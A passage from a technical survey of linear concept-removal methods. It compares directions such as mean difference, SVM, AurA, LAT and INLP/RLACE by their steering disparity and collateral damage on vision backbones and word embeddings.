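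The methods differed more in how much they reduced the network's reliance on the band-aid. Pahde and colleagues measured this with techniques that divide a network's output among the pixels of the image. In VGG16, the share assigned to the band-aid fell from 0.51 to 0.31 with the mean difference, to 0.43 with logistic regression and to 0.46 with the SVM. In ResNet50, it fell from 0.34 to 0.22 with the mean difference and to 0.24 with logistic regression. It didn't change in EfficientNet-B0 or ViT with any method. These figures are less certain than those for the timestamp, because locating the artifacts automatically is prone to error.

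### How SwordBench tests projection

RR-ClArC retrains the network, so its results don't show the effect of simply projecting a direction out. Zaigrajew and colleagues test this in their benchmark, SwordBench. They project a concept direction out of the final activations of DINOv2, CLIP or SigLIP and measure how this changes the accuracy of a small classifier (one or two layers) trained on those activations.

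Using the final activations avoids having to choose a layer. It also avoids the "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for an edit to an earlier one. But the benchmark therefore doesn't test edits to the middle layers, where the concept can still affect many later computations.

The benchmark leaves out two methods designed for erasure. One is INLP, which repeats the projection with new directions. Besides the risk of damage mentioned earlier, Zaigrajew and colleagues object that users would have to tune the number of repetitions for every concept and task. They add that a single projection is often enough for artificial concepts, although their results for image corruptions, described below, don't support this.

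They also leave out LEACE, for two reasons. It transforms the activations before projecting, whereas the methods in the benchmark usually work with raw activations, and it needs an estimate of how all 768 activations vary together, which is hard to get from at most 500 examples per group. But LEACE equalises the group means even with a poor estimate, as the previous section showed, so the shortage of data should make the edit larger than necessary, not make the erasure fail. Without LEACE, the benchmark can compare directions for use in a projection, but it can't show whether a projection is the best way to remove a concept.

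### Collateral damage and steering disparity

Two measures describe the result of a projection. Collateral damage is the accuracy lost on images that never contained the concept:

collateral damage = accuracy on clean images − accuracy on clean images after projection

Steering disparity measures how much of the harm done by an inserted concept remains after the projection:

steering disparity = (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on edited images after projection) / (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on edited images)

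Suppose a classifier recognises 48 of 50 clean photographs of cats, but only 40 when the word "husky" is printed across them. After projection, it recognises 47 of the clean photographs and 46 of those with the word. The collateral damage is 96% − 94%, or 2 percentage points. The number recognised with the word was originally 8 below the clean score of 48 and is now 2 below it, so the steering disparity is 2/8 = 0.25.

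A steering disparity of 0 means full recovery, 1 means the projection didn't help, and values above 1 mean it made things worse. If the classifier recognised only 36 of the edited photographs after projection, the disparity would be 12/8 = 1.5. Since the measure is a ratio, it doesn't show how harmful the concept was to begin with. When the concept makes the classifier miss only a few photographs, each one has a large effect on the score.

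### Removing watermarks

The first test uses the watermarked photographs of ImageNet-W. Zaigrajew and colleagues chose ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,170 training images and 50 test images per class. During training, they added copies of the images with the correct class name printed on them, which encouraged the classifier to rely on the words. They then tested it with misleading words and kept the two most harmful cases, "husky" on cats and "church" on goldfish.

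The words lowered accuracy by 42 and 24 percentage points respectively with CLIP, and by 16 and 12 with SigLIP. They had no effect with DINOv2. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 doesn't respond to written words because it learned from images without captions. The watermark results cover only CLIP and SigLIP because DINOv2 had no loss of accuracy for a projection to reverse.

The table gives the steering disparity for directions computed from images of all ten classes. In each cell, the first number is for counterfactual pairs, and the second is for groups that contain different photographs. SAS is the sparse-autoencoder method that discards features active in both groups.

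| Method | CLIP, "husky" on cats | CLIP, "church" on goldfish | SigLIP, "husky" on cats | SigLIP, "church" on goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 0.00 / 1.3 | 0.00 / 3.6 | 0.04 / 3.1 | 0.15 / 2.2 |
| Mean difference | 0.40 / 0.36 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.22 |
| Median difference | 0.30 / 0.36 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| AurA | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
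| SAS | 0.23 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.32 / 0.24 | 0.49 / 0.56 |
| Logistic regression | 0.67 / 0.44 | 0.32 / 0.23 | 0.49 / 0.24 | 0.66 / 0.69 |
| SVM | 0.83 / 0.63 | 0.43 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| First principal component | 0.18 / 0.05 | 0.13 / 0.17 | 3.6 / 3.5 | 2.6 / 3.6 |

With counterfactual pairs, LAT removed the watermark's effect almost completely, although its direction was a much worse detector than most other methods' directions. Without pairs, projecting out LAT's direction did more harm than leaving the watermark in place. This fits the earlier explanation that differences between unrelated images mostly contain distractors. It is less clear why LAT did better than the mean difference when both used pairs. The same word may shift different images in different ways, and LAT may capture more of that variation than the mean difference, which removes only the average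 shift.

The mean difference had a lower steering disparity than logistic regression and the SVM in all eight comparisons, and pairing the images had little effect. This agrees with the mathematical result that projecting out a classifier direction leaves a gap between the group means. The difference between methods was substantial with CLIP, which misclassified 21 of the 50 cat photographs when the word "husky" was added. About 8 of these remained wrong with the mean difference and 17 with the SVM. With SigLIP, the same word caused only 8 errors, so the scores of 0.11 and 0.39 correspond to about one photograph and three.

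The benchmark repeats each test with five random seeds, and many of the scores barely change from seed to seed. But every run uses the same 50 test photographs, so this stability doesn't show that the ranking would hold for other photographs of cats.

The choice of training images can also change the ranking. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used pairs from only the affected class, such as cats with and without "husky", logistic regression improved in all four tests. For "church" on goldfish with CLIP, logistic regression's steering disparity fell from 0.32 to 0.00, and SAS and the principal component also reached 0.00. LAT's disparity rose from 0.00 to 0.20 in that test and from 0.15 to 0.42 in the same test with SigLIP. The paper's conclusion that only LAT is consistently best on watermarks, which holds for pairs from all ten classes, therefore does not hold when the pairs come from one class.

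The principal component did well with CLIP but very badly with SigLIP. In the two SigLIP tests with pairs, it also lowered accuracy on clean images by about nine percentage points. No other method lowered it by more than 0.4 points, so the watermark tests are of little use for measuring the collateral damage from most methods. A watermark is easy to separate from the contents of a photograph, and the classifier only has to distinguish ten very different classes.

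### Removing noise and blur

The second test uses ImageNet-C, a set of photographs degraded in 19 ways at five levels of severity. Zaigrajew and colleagues report results for shot noise, which resembles the speckle in photographs taken in poor light, and glass blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass. They excluded the highest severity because it often hides the object. Unlike the watermarks, these corruptions also lower accuracy with DINOv2, so the test covers all three backbones.

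Almost every method detected the corruptions perfectly or nearly so, but projecting out the directions restored little of the lost accuracy:

| Backbone and corruption | Mean difference | Logistic regression | SVM | First principal component | Lowest of any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, shot noise | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 (principal component) |
| CLIP, glass blur | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.12 (principal component) |
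| DINOv2, shot noise | 0.97 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.97 (mean difference) |
| DINOv2, glass blur | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.94 (S&PTopK) |
| SigLIP, shot noise | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 (principal component) |
| SigLIP, glass blur | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.81 (AurA) |

Zaigrajew and colleagues' tables don't support their conclusion that the principal component is the best method for these corruptions. The method had the lowest steering disparity in only three of the six tests. One of these was glass blur with CLIP, where every method made the classifier worse. In its best result, shot noise with CLIP, it restored 30% of the lost accuracy. With DINOv2, it had the highest steering disparity of any method for both corruptions.

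Most methods cause no collateral damage on ImageNet-C. For shot noise with DINOv2, the principal component causes 0.4 percentage points of damage, more than any other method, although the paper states that it consistently causes the least.

Blur destroys detail that the classifier needs, whereas a watermark adds something to the photograph. Projection can remove the part of the activations that indicates blur, but it can't restore detail that the backbone never received, such as the shape of an ear. A steering disparity near 1 may therefore mean either that the method found the wrong direction or that no projection could have restored the accuracy. Because the best methods also failed, these tests are weak evidence for preferring one direction to another.

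### Concepts that are harder to insert

Timestamps and watermarks are simpler than most concepts. They look much the same in every image, and researchers can add them without changing anything else. By contrast, "wearing a hat" covers many kinds of hat, and hats are more common in some settings than in others. The main weakness of the mean difference is that it includes whatever tends to accompany the concept. Researchers can prevent such associations by choosing which photographs get a watermark. SwordBench's watermark tests do so even without pairs, so they test the mean difference under favourable conditions.

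Computer graphics can provide exact pairs for more complex concepts. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) found no existing dataset of such pairs for traffic scenes, so its images come from CARLA, a driving simulator that can render the same scene repeatedly with only one concept changed. For real photographs, *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) uses a generative model to remove a concept using a written prompt. This could extend the tests to concepts such as hats, but the generative model may also change the hair or the background, in which case the difference between the two images would not be the true shift for the hat alone.

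## Tests on natural images with three vision models

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested removal on natural concepts, such as mustaches on faces and rulers beside skin lesions, using four sets of photographs and the same three backbones. These tests lack counterfactual pairs, so they can't show whether a projection undoes a concept's effect. They mainly measure unintended damage to information other than the concept.

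### The photographs and the tasks

CelebA has labels for facial attributes but no separate classification task, so Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a classifier to predict "male" and projected out each of the other 39 attributes in turn. Collateral damage for "mustache" is the accuracy that this classifier loses on faces without a mustache when "mustache" is projected out.

On ISIC, the classifier separates benign from malignant skin lesions, and the concepts are dark corners, hairs, gel bubbles and rulers. Rulers appear beside 31% of benign lesions and 81% of malignant ones in the training photographs, but beside 86% and 8% in the test photographs. The split is designed so that a classifier that has learned to associate rulers with cancer will do badly in testing.

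Waterbirds has a similar misleading correlation in its training images. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the concepts are the backgrounds, "land" and "water". In training, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background, but in the test images only half do.

Counteranimal contains images of animals in their usual surroundings for training and in unusual ones, such as a polar bear on grass, for testing. Zaigrajew and colleagues used it only with CLIP and did not measure collateral damage, so its results come later in this section.

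### Collateral damage on each backbone

The table gives collateral damage in percentage points, averaged over 39 attributes for CelebA and four artifacts for ISIC. S&PTopK and SAE-AurA did the least damage overall among the methods based on sparse autoencoders.

| Backbone | Images | SVM | Logistic regression | Mean difference | AurA | S&PTopK | SAE-AurA | First principal component | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
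| DINOv2 | CelebA | 0.02 | 0.35 | 15.3 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 8.26 | 2.77 |
| DINOv2 | ISIC | 1.55 | 2.30 | 9.02 | 6.13 | 0.72 | 1.23 | 12.9 | 9.96 |
| DINOv2 | Waterbirds, "land" | 2.55 | 4.00 | 4.52 | 3.24 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| DINOv2 | Waterbirds, "water" | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.69 | 1.14 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| CLIP | CelebA | 0.20 | 1.23 | 17.6 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 49.5 | 33.9 |
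| CLIP | ISIC | 4.14 | 4.65 | 4.36 | 2.76 | 1.95 | 3.73 | 2.50 | 2.70 |
| CLIP | Waterbirds, "land" | 5.63 | 5.21 | 3.38 | 4.14 | 4.14 | 2.45 | 3.49 | 0.79 |
| CLIP | Waterbirds, "water" | 4.73 | 4.80 | 1.93 | 2.00 | 2.11 | 0.45 | 3.97 | 0.03 |
| SigLIP | CelebA | 0.32 | 1.27 | 11.3 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 32.9 | 25.1 |
| SigLIP | ISIC | 1.67 | 1.76 | 7.70 | 3.35 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 1.91 | 1.27 |
| SigLIP | Waterbirds, "land" | 11.6 | 11.6 | 6.73 | 1.10 | 8.32 | 5.25 | 13.3 | 5.49 |
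| SigLIP | Waterbirds, "water" | 2.52 | 2.49 | 2.42 | 0.21 | 1.73 | 1.31 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

On CelebA, the SVM's directions caused at most a third of a point of damage, while the mean difference caused between 11 and 18 points and the median difference caused about as much. Computing the mean difference inside a sparse autoencoder didn't help, with damage of 16.2, 17.7 and 10.4 points on the three backbones. The SVM also detected the attributes better, with an average AUC of 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 for the mean difference.

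A direction does not have to come from a trained classifier to be harmless. AurA involves no training and uses the same two groups of photographs as the mean difference, yet its damage on CelebA was always below 0.7 points.

The damage also depended on the backbone. Projecting out the principal component caused a drop of 8 points with DINOv2, 33 with SigLIP and almost 50 with CLIP. One possible reason, which Zaigrajew and colleagues did not test, is that the main variation among faces is closer to the difference between men and women in the models that learned from captions (CLIP and SigLIP) than in DINOv2.

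S&PTopK did the least damage on CelebA with CLIP and SigLIP but not with DINOv2. DINOv2's sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activations less accurately than the other two, and Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that this caused the difference. They ran two variants each of S&PTopK, SAE-AurA and the principal component and reported the one that performed better overall, which slightly favours these methods over those with a single version.

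### Gains that look like damage

Zaigrajew and colleagues report collateral damage as an absolute value, so a gain of five points looks the same as a loss of five points. The largest figures on CelebA are very likely losses. Accuracy can't rise by 49.5 points unless it starts at 50.5% or lower, and even a 15-point gain would require a starting accuracy of at most 85%, which is poor for a task as easy as telling men from women.

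It matters much more on Waterbirds. The damage from removing "land" is measured on 2,897 photographs with water in the background, and 78% of these show landbirds. A classifier that relies on the background will mistake many of these landbirds for waterbirds. If projecting out "land" weakens that reliance, accuracy should rise. The 11.6 points for the SVM with SigLIP could therefore be a large loss or a large gain in accuracy.

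On ISIC, gains and losses can also cancel. SAE-AurA's figure with SigLIP is 0.43 points, and two standard errors across the four artifacts is 4.28 points. If the four values were all positive and averaged 0.43, two standard errors could be no more than 0.86. Zaigrajew and colleagues must therefore have averaged positive and negative values, typically around four points in size, before taking the absolute value. The SVM's results on CelebA, by contrast, varied so little between attributes that large changes can't have cancelled out to produce its low averages.

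Even without this problem, the uncertainty on ISIC is too large to rank the methods firmly. With CLIP, the mean difference scored 4.36 ± 8.19 points and the SVM 4.14 ± 3.63. The mean difference was clearly worse than the SVM on only one of the three datasets, CelebA.

### Two measures of overlap

If the directions for two concepts are similar, projecting out one will also remove part of the other. Zaigrajew and colleagues measure this overlap in two ways. The maximum similarity of a concept c is its highest cosine similarity with the direction of any other concept j in the dataset:

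MS(c) = max over j ≠ c of v_c·v_j

Cross-concept robustness measures how well a concept's direction still detects it after the removal of another concept. For each other concept j, they project v_j out of the activations, compute the AUC of v_c again and divide it by the original AUC. The lowest of these ratios is the score:

CCR(c) = min over j ≠ c of AUC(c after removing j) / AUC(c)

For example, suppose the AUC for "smiling" is 0.90. If removing "high cheekbones" lowers it to 0.72, and removing any other attribute lowers it by less, the robustness of "smiling" is 0.72/0.90 = 0.80. The measure isn't symmetric, so removing "smiling" might lower the AUC for "high cheekbones" by less.

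The averages for CelebA were as follows:

| Method | MS, DINOv2 | MS, CLIP | MS, SigLIP | CCR, DINOv2 | CCR, CLIP | CCR, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| S&PTopK | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Mean difference | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| AurA | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| SAE-AurA | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
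| First principal component | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Overlap between the directions for different attributes can't be the main cause of collateral damage, though Zaigrajew and colleagues propose cross-concept robustness as an early warning of it. The SVM's directions overlapped less than the mean difference's and did less damage, which fits their proposal. But AurA's overlap was nearly the same as the mean difference's on every backbone, and with CLIP it did a thirtieth of the damage. SAE-AurA's directions for different attributes were almost identical and still did almost no damage.

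Both measures can also give misleadingly good scores. Maximum similarity keeps the sign of the cosine, so two exactly opposite directions score −1, the best possible result, even though projecting out one removes the other completely. This matters for "land" and "water", which most methods represent as near-opposites. Cross-concept robustness is a ratio, so a direction that detects nothing can get a perfect score. On Waterbirds with DINOv2, LAT's AUC was close to chance (0.47 for "land" and 0.54 for "water"), but its robustness was 1.00 for both.

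### Why removing "mustache" can damage "male"

Nearly every CelebA face with a mustache is labelled "male", as are more than 99% of faces with a goatee, a necktie or a bald head. The mean differences for these attributes therefore include much of the information the task classifier needs.

Suppose one activation is 2 for men and 0 for women, and another is 1 for faces with a mustache and 0 for other faces. The classifier outputs "male" if the first activation is above 1. If all the faces with a mustache and 40% of the others are men's, the average activations are (2, 1) with a mustache and (0.8, 0) without, so the mean difference is (1.2, 1).

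Projecting out this direction moves the activations for a man without a mustache from (2, 0) to (0.82, −0.98), while those for a woman stay at (0, 0). The classifier now labels both "not male", so it gets every man without a mustache wrong, and the collateral damage is 40 points. An SVM trained on the same faces would use only the second activation, because that is enough to separate the groups. Its direction would be (0, 1), and projecting that out would cause no collateral damage.

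The example also shows a second possible cause. Zaigrajew and colleagues use an uncentred projection, which sets the component along v to zero even if its average is far from zero. A centred projection would set it to the average instead:

h' = h − (v·(h − m))v

Here m is the average of all the activations. If 4% of the faces have a mustache, the centred projection changes the man's first activation to 1.34 and the woman's to 0.52. These values are 0.82 apart, as they are after the uncentred projection, but now they are on opposite sides of the threshold, so the classifier gets both right. The two projections differ only by the shift (v·m)v, which is the same for every input.

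Real faces vary much more, so bringing men and women closer together would cause some errors even with centring. The benchmark has no centred version, so its results don't show how much of the damage comes from the association with sex and how much from the shift.

The published results are consistent with both causes. If the association with sex matters, the damage should be large for attributes such as "mustache" and small for those that men and women share. Zaigrajew and colleagues don't list the damage for each attribute, but it varied widely. For the mean difference with DINOv2, the reported uncertainty implies a standard deviation of about 15 points between attributes, as large as the average damage.

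The result for the principal component with CLIP is evidence for a shift. Accuracy fell by 49.5 points, so the classifier was right at most 50.5% of the time. Always answering "not male" would do better, since about 61% of the test photographs are not labelled "male". Loss of information alone can't reduce accuracy below that level, because moving the classifier's threshold could restore it. At least some of the drop must therefore come from a threshold that no longer suits the projected activations. An uncentred projection could cause this mismatch, but so could other changes to the activations.

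Unbalanced groups and an uncentred projection don't explain why AurA does less damage, because AurA starts from the same groups and also uses an uncentred projection. The reason may be that large activation values have little influence on AurA's direction, whereas they can dominate a mean difference, but no experiment in the benchmark isolates that property.

### Low damage without removal

A method can avoid collateral damage by removing very little. In a space with 768 dimensions, a random direction accounts for, on average, 1/768 of an activation vector's squared length, so projecting it out would usually make no difference to a classifier. Removing a random direction would therefore score almost perfectly on collateral damage while leaving the concept in place. The benchmark doesn't include a random direction for comparison.

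Some of the directions it does include come close to this. On Waterbirds with DINOv2, the principal component did 0.07 points of damage for "land" and 0.10 for "water", among the lowest figures in the table. But its AUC was only 0.51 and 0.53, so the direction had almost nothing to do with the background.

The near-identical directions of SAE-AurA may be a less obvious case, because they do detect attributes, with an average AUC of 0.81 on CelebA with DINOv2. Each direction may consist mostly of a part shared by all the attributes, along which every face has about the same value, plus a small part of its own. The shared part would add a constant to every score, which doesn't affect the AUC, and only the small part would distinguish faces with the attribute from those without it. The projection would then remove mainly the shared part and leave nearly all of the attribute. This would explain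 the high overlap, the good detection and the absence of damage, but Zaigrajew and colleagues didn't check for it.

There is a mathematical reason to doubt the SVM, since removing a classifier's direction generally leaves the concept detectable. The watermark tests support this doubt. With CLIP, the SVM and S&PTopK left most of the harm from the "husky" watermark in place, while the mean difference and AurA removed most of it.

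AurA did little damage on CelebA and removed that watermark well. This is promising, but the two results come from different tests, and nobody has shown that AurA removes "mustache" from a face. AurA was also less successful at removing "church" with SigLIP.

Zero damage may also be the wrong target for such strongly associated concepts. As in the earlier example of gender and profession, an edit that prevents every linear classifier from detecting mustaches must also change the information about sex in the activations. In the example with two activations, a classifier could still work after this change, but one with a smaller margin for error might not.

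### Where the order changes

On Waterbirds, the mean difference scored lower than the SVM for both backgrounds with CLIP and SigLIP, and higher for both with DINOv2. The two methods differed by at most 5 points, compared with at least 11 on CelebA.

The choice of examples probably explains why the mean difference did so much better here. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared landbirds on land with landbirds on water to find the "land" direction, and waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land to find the "water" direction. Each comparison keeps the kind of bird constant, so the average difference contains little information about the task. When they sampled examples randomly in preliminary tests, the directions represented the birds instead of the backgrounds. The benchmark doesn't include the equivalent comparison on CelebA, between men with mustaches and men without them.

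Matching doesn't explain why DINOv2 reverses the order. The training set contains only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so chance may have affected the directions, particularly the SVM's. The figures are also absolute values, so the method with the higher figure may have improved accuracy. Zaigrajew and colleagues consider the dataset low in quality because its two concepts are near-opposites, and they report its results only in an appendix.

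The test on Counteranimal gives the classifier a chance to adapt. Zaigrajew and colleagues projected all the background directions out of the data, trained a new classifier on the result and compared it with one trained on the original data. Since every training photograph of a given animal has the same kind of background, removing the backgrounds should force the new classifier to pay attention to the animal. They report the change in accuracy on animals in unusual surroundings:

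| Method | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AurA | +2.4 |
| Median difference | +2.2 |
| Logistic regression on a sparse autoencoder (SAE-LR) | +2.1 |
| SVM | +1.9 |
| Logistic regression | +1.6 |
| Mean difference | +1.4 |
| S&PTopK | +1.1 |
| First principal component | −0.7 |
| LAT | −1.8 |

With a retrained classifier, the mean difference was no longer far behind the SVM. The gap was half a point, or about 23 of the 4,679 test photographs, and the median difference scored slightly higher than both. This fits the idea that much of the damage on CelebA came from activations moving while the classifier stayed fixed, though the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be a real test.

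The SVM and logistic regression detected the backgrounds perfectly (AUC 1.0) but did not produce the largest gains. In the training photographs, every black swan is on water and every polar bear is on snow. A classifier can therefore detect "water" perfectly by recognising swans, and a direction that represents swans is of little use for removing water.

### Probes that learn the surroundings

This problem also occurs in datasets without deliberate traps. The probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained on false positives recognised concepts almost as well as ordinary probes did. Both kinds seem to detect a concept's surroundings in large part. For "car", the images that best matched an ordinary classifier's direction contained roads, vegetation and buildings as well as cars. For "building", many directions relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests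 that the photograph was taken outdoors.

To measure this reliance on backgrounds, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cut objects out of their test photographs and placed them on random backgrounds. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for logistic regression and from 80% to 54% for the mean difference, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained probes using the outlines of objects, rewarding evidence from inside the outline. These probes were only 63% accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy fell only to 59% when the backgrounds changed. Some of the decline may have occurred because pasted images look unnatural, but the smaller drop for the outline-trained probes suggests that the main reason was the loss of the original background.

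As the training sets grew from 10 to 250 images per group, classifiers became more accurate on random backgrounds, but the mean difference did not. Suppose 99 of 100 photographs of horses include grass. The average will contain 99% of the usual "grass" activation, and the one horse on a beach will barely change it. A classifier is trained to label the beach photograph correctly too, which favors relying less on grass. With more data, the mean-difference directions for different concepts also became more alike.

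Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the mean difference may be well suited to removing biases, because it captures everything that accompanies the concept. For example, someone who wants to remove every clue to a patient's sex from medical images might also want to remove neckties. This property is a drawback, however, when the goal is to remove neckties but keep information about sex.

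When the examples contain no such associations, averages can do better than probes. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, computed directions for six colours from artificial images of coloured shapes. They then tried to change the colours that three vision-language models (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3) perceived in 60 real photographs. For each part of the image, they removed the component along the true colour and added the same amount along another:

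h' = h − (v_red·h)v_red + (v_red·h)v_blue

With this edit, Qwen described a red rose as blue. Directions computed from averages consistently outperformed those from probes. However, the averages came from images with a single shape and the probes from crowded scenes, so the difference may be due to the training images rather than the method. A successful color swap also doesn't show what else the edit changed.

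### Remedies for correlated concepts

Matched examples are the simplest remedy, but they require enough photographs that show one concept without the other. Other approaches correct the directions after training. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues subtracted from each probe's direction the part it shared with the probe trained on false positives. For "car", synthetic images generated to match the corrected direction showed much less road and vegetation. The researchers did not measure whether the corrected directions were better for removing concepts.

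Another option is to make the directions for different concepts orthogonal. *Post-hoc concept disentanglement* (Erogullari et al., 2025) does this by adjusting directions that have already been computed. Orthogonal directions don't interfere with one another under projection, but making them orthogonal can move them away from the concepts they are meant to represent.

Whether this trade-off pays seems to depend on the backbone. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, computed directions for 26 CelebA attributes from written descriptions such as "a photo of a person smiling". They then applied Löwdin orthogonalisation, which replaces a set of vectors with the closest orthogonal set, changing all of them a little instead of keeping the first one fixed. They used each direction to find and mask the relevant part of a face, and measured how much the mask changed a classifier's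 output. The table shows how well the resulting ranking of attributes agreed with one based on human-drawn outlines, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Backbone | Original directions | Orthogonal directions |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| CLIP | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| OpenCLIP-H | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Perception | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Orthogonalisation improved results with SigLIP, made no real difference with OpenCLIP-H and hurt results with the other two. The effects were much smaller on a second dataset, COCO-Stuff, where SigLIP was again the only backbone to benefit. These figures are for finding a concept in an image, so they are only indirect evidence about removing a concept.

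Joint estimation addresses the cause of the overlap instead. Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, fit all the concepts at once with ridge regression, predicting the activations from the labels:

B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹ YᵀZ/n

Z contains the centred activations of n images, Y contains their centred labels for every concept, and α is the penalty strength. Each row of B is the change in activations associated with one concept when the other labels stay the same. In the face example, the mean difference for "mustache" was (1.2, 1). With a very small penalty, joint regression gives almost exactly (0, 1), because it attributes the difference between men and women to the label "male".

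Zhou and Gerych tested this on photographs of objects that a multimodal language model had labelled for 256 concepts. They started from a version of SigLIP 2 with a small trained network, called an adapter, on top. Replacing mean differences with joint estimates reduced the typical cosine similarity between two concepts (the root mean square over all pairs) from 0.171 to 0.111. Training the adapter to push the joint estimates apart reduced it further to 0.057.

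Lower overlap did not always make the directions more useful. In one test, Zhou and Gerych added up the directions for ten attributes of an image and tried to find that image among 278. The right image was among the top five 57% of the time with mean differences and 58% with joint estimates. The retrained adapter raised this to 73%, but it changes the activation space, so a classifier trained on the old activations would also need retraining.

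The separation also made detection worse. On a subset of 174 concepts, the average AUC was 0.91 for mean differences and 0.87 for the full method, because the mean differences still included associated concepts, which helped detection. Zhou and Gerych didn't test removal. Joint regression can correct only for labelled concepts, so if "male" were missing from the list, the direction for "mustache" would still contain the difference between men and women.

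## Tests of what remains after removal

A projection that does little damage may have removed very little. To check, researchers train a new classifier on the edited activations and see whether it can still predict the concept. They can't reuse the original classifier, because projecting out its direction gives every input the same score. Most of these tests come from research on language, where the concept is often gender or a grammatical feature.

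### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this test into a removal method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A classifier's nullspace is the set of activation vectors that its weights map to zero. The method works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Project out the classifier's direction, which moves every example into its nullspace.
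3. Train a new classifier on the result and project out its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common label.

Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the rounds combine into a single projection. For a concept with two values, every round removes one dimension.

In the earlier example, where two activations have a correlation of 0.8, a new probe still reaches an AUC of 0.75 after the first round. The second round removes the only remaining dimension, which sets every activation to zero. Projecting out the mean difference would have hidden the concept in one round and kept the second activation intact.

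Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, using the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear SVM classified the two groups with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds. The researchers concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions.

### INLP and RLACE on the same data

The 2022 paper on RLACE, which searches for the projection that makes a concept hardest to predict, contradicts that conclusion. On the same word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to almost 50% by removing a single direction with RLACE. With INLP, the classifier's accuracy was still above chance after they had removed 20 directions.

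They repeated the comparison on short biographies labelled with gender and profession. The activations came from the language model BERT, either in its original form or after further training to predict professions, and they reduced these to 300 dimensions. After each edit, they retrained the linear classifier that predicts the profession. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Edit | Gender, original BERT | Profession, original BERT | Gender, further-trained BERT | Profession, further-trained BERT |
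|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 79.1 | 96.9 | 85.1 |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5 | 78.9 | 54.6 | 85.1 |
| RLACE, 100 directions | 52.8 | 77.3 | 54.3 | 85.0 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0 | 79.1 | 93.5 | 85.1 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2 | 71.9 | 53.0 | 85.0 |
| Always guessing the most common label | 53.5 | 30.0 | 53.5 | 30.0 |

In the original BERT, INLP had to remove about 100 directions to do what RLACE did by removing one, and this lowered accuracy on professions by seven points. The number of directions doesn't fully explain the drop, since removing 100 directions with RLACE lowered accuracy by only two points. INLP's directions evidently carried more information about professions than RLACE's did.

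Ravfogel and colleagues explain why the best direction for predicting a concept is not the best one to remove. For a classifier trained on squared error, the best direction for prediction is the covariance between the activations and the label, corrected for how the activations vary together. The best direction to remove is the uncorrected covariance, as in RLACE's exact solution for squared error. INLP removes the corrected direction, so some of the covariance remains for the next round. They prove that INLP is optimal for objectives without such a correction, such as finding the direction of greatest covariance with the label. They have no proof for logistic regression, but removing one direction was enough in all their experiments. The number of rounds INLP needs is therefore a poor measure of how many dimensions a concept occupies.

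*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* connects INLP and RLACE. If INLP replaces each full projection with a small step that makes the concept harder to predict, then refits the probe, it becomes the same kind of game as RLACE.

The mean difference, which needs no search, also does well against INLP. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares one projection along the mean difference with 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. Linear classifiers were about equally bad at detecting gender after either edit, but the single projection changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP scored better on a test of stereotyped word associations. The paper gives a reason to doubt that INLP had removed a subtler kind of bias, since most of its effects came after linear classifiers had already stopped detecting gender.

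### Testing whether a network uses a property

A newly trained classifier can show that information about a concept is present, but the network may never use it. Showing that the information is absent is more informative because, as *LEACE* points out, a network can't use a concept that its activations carry no information about. However, a linear classifier's failure rules out only information that linear classifiers can read, and the network's later layers are usually nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that the classifier missed.

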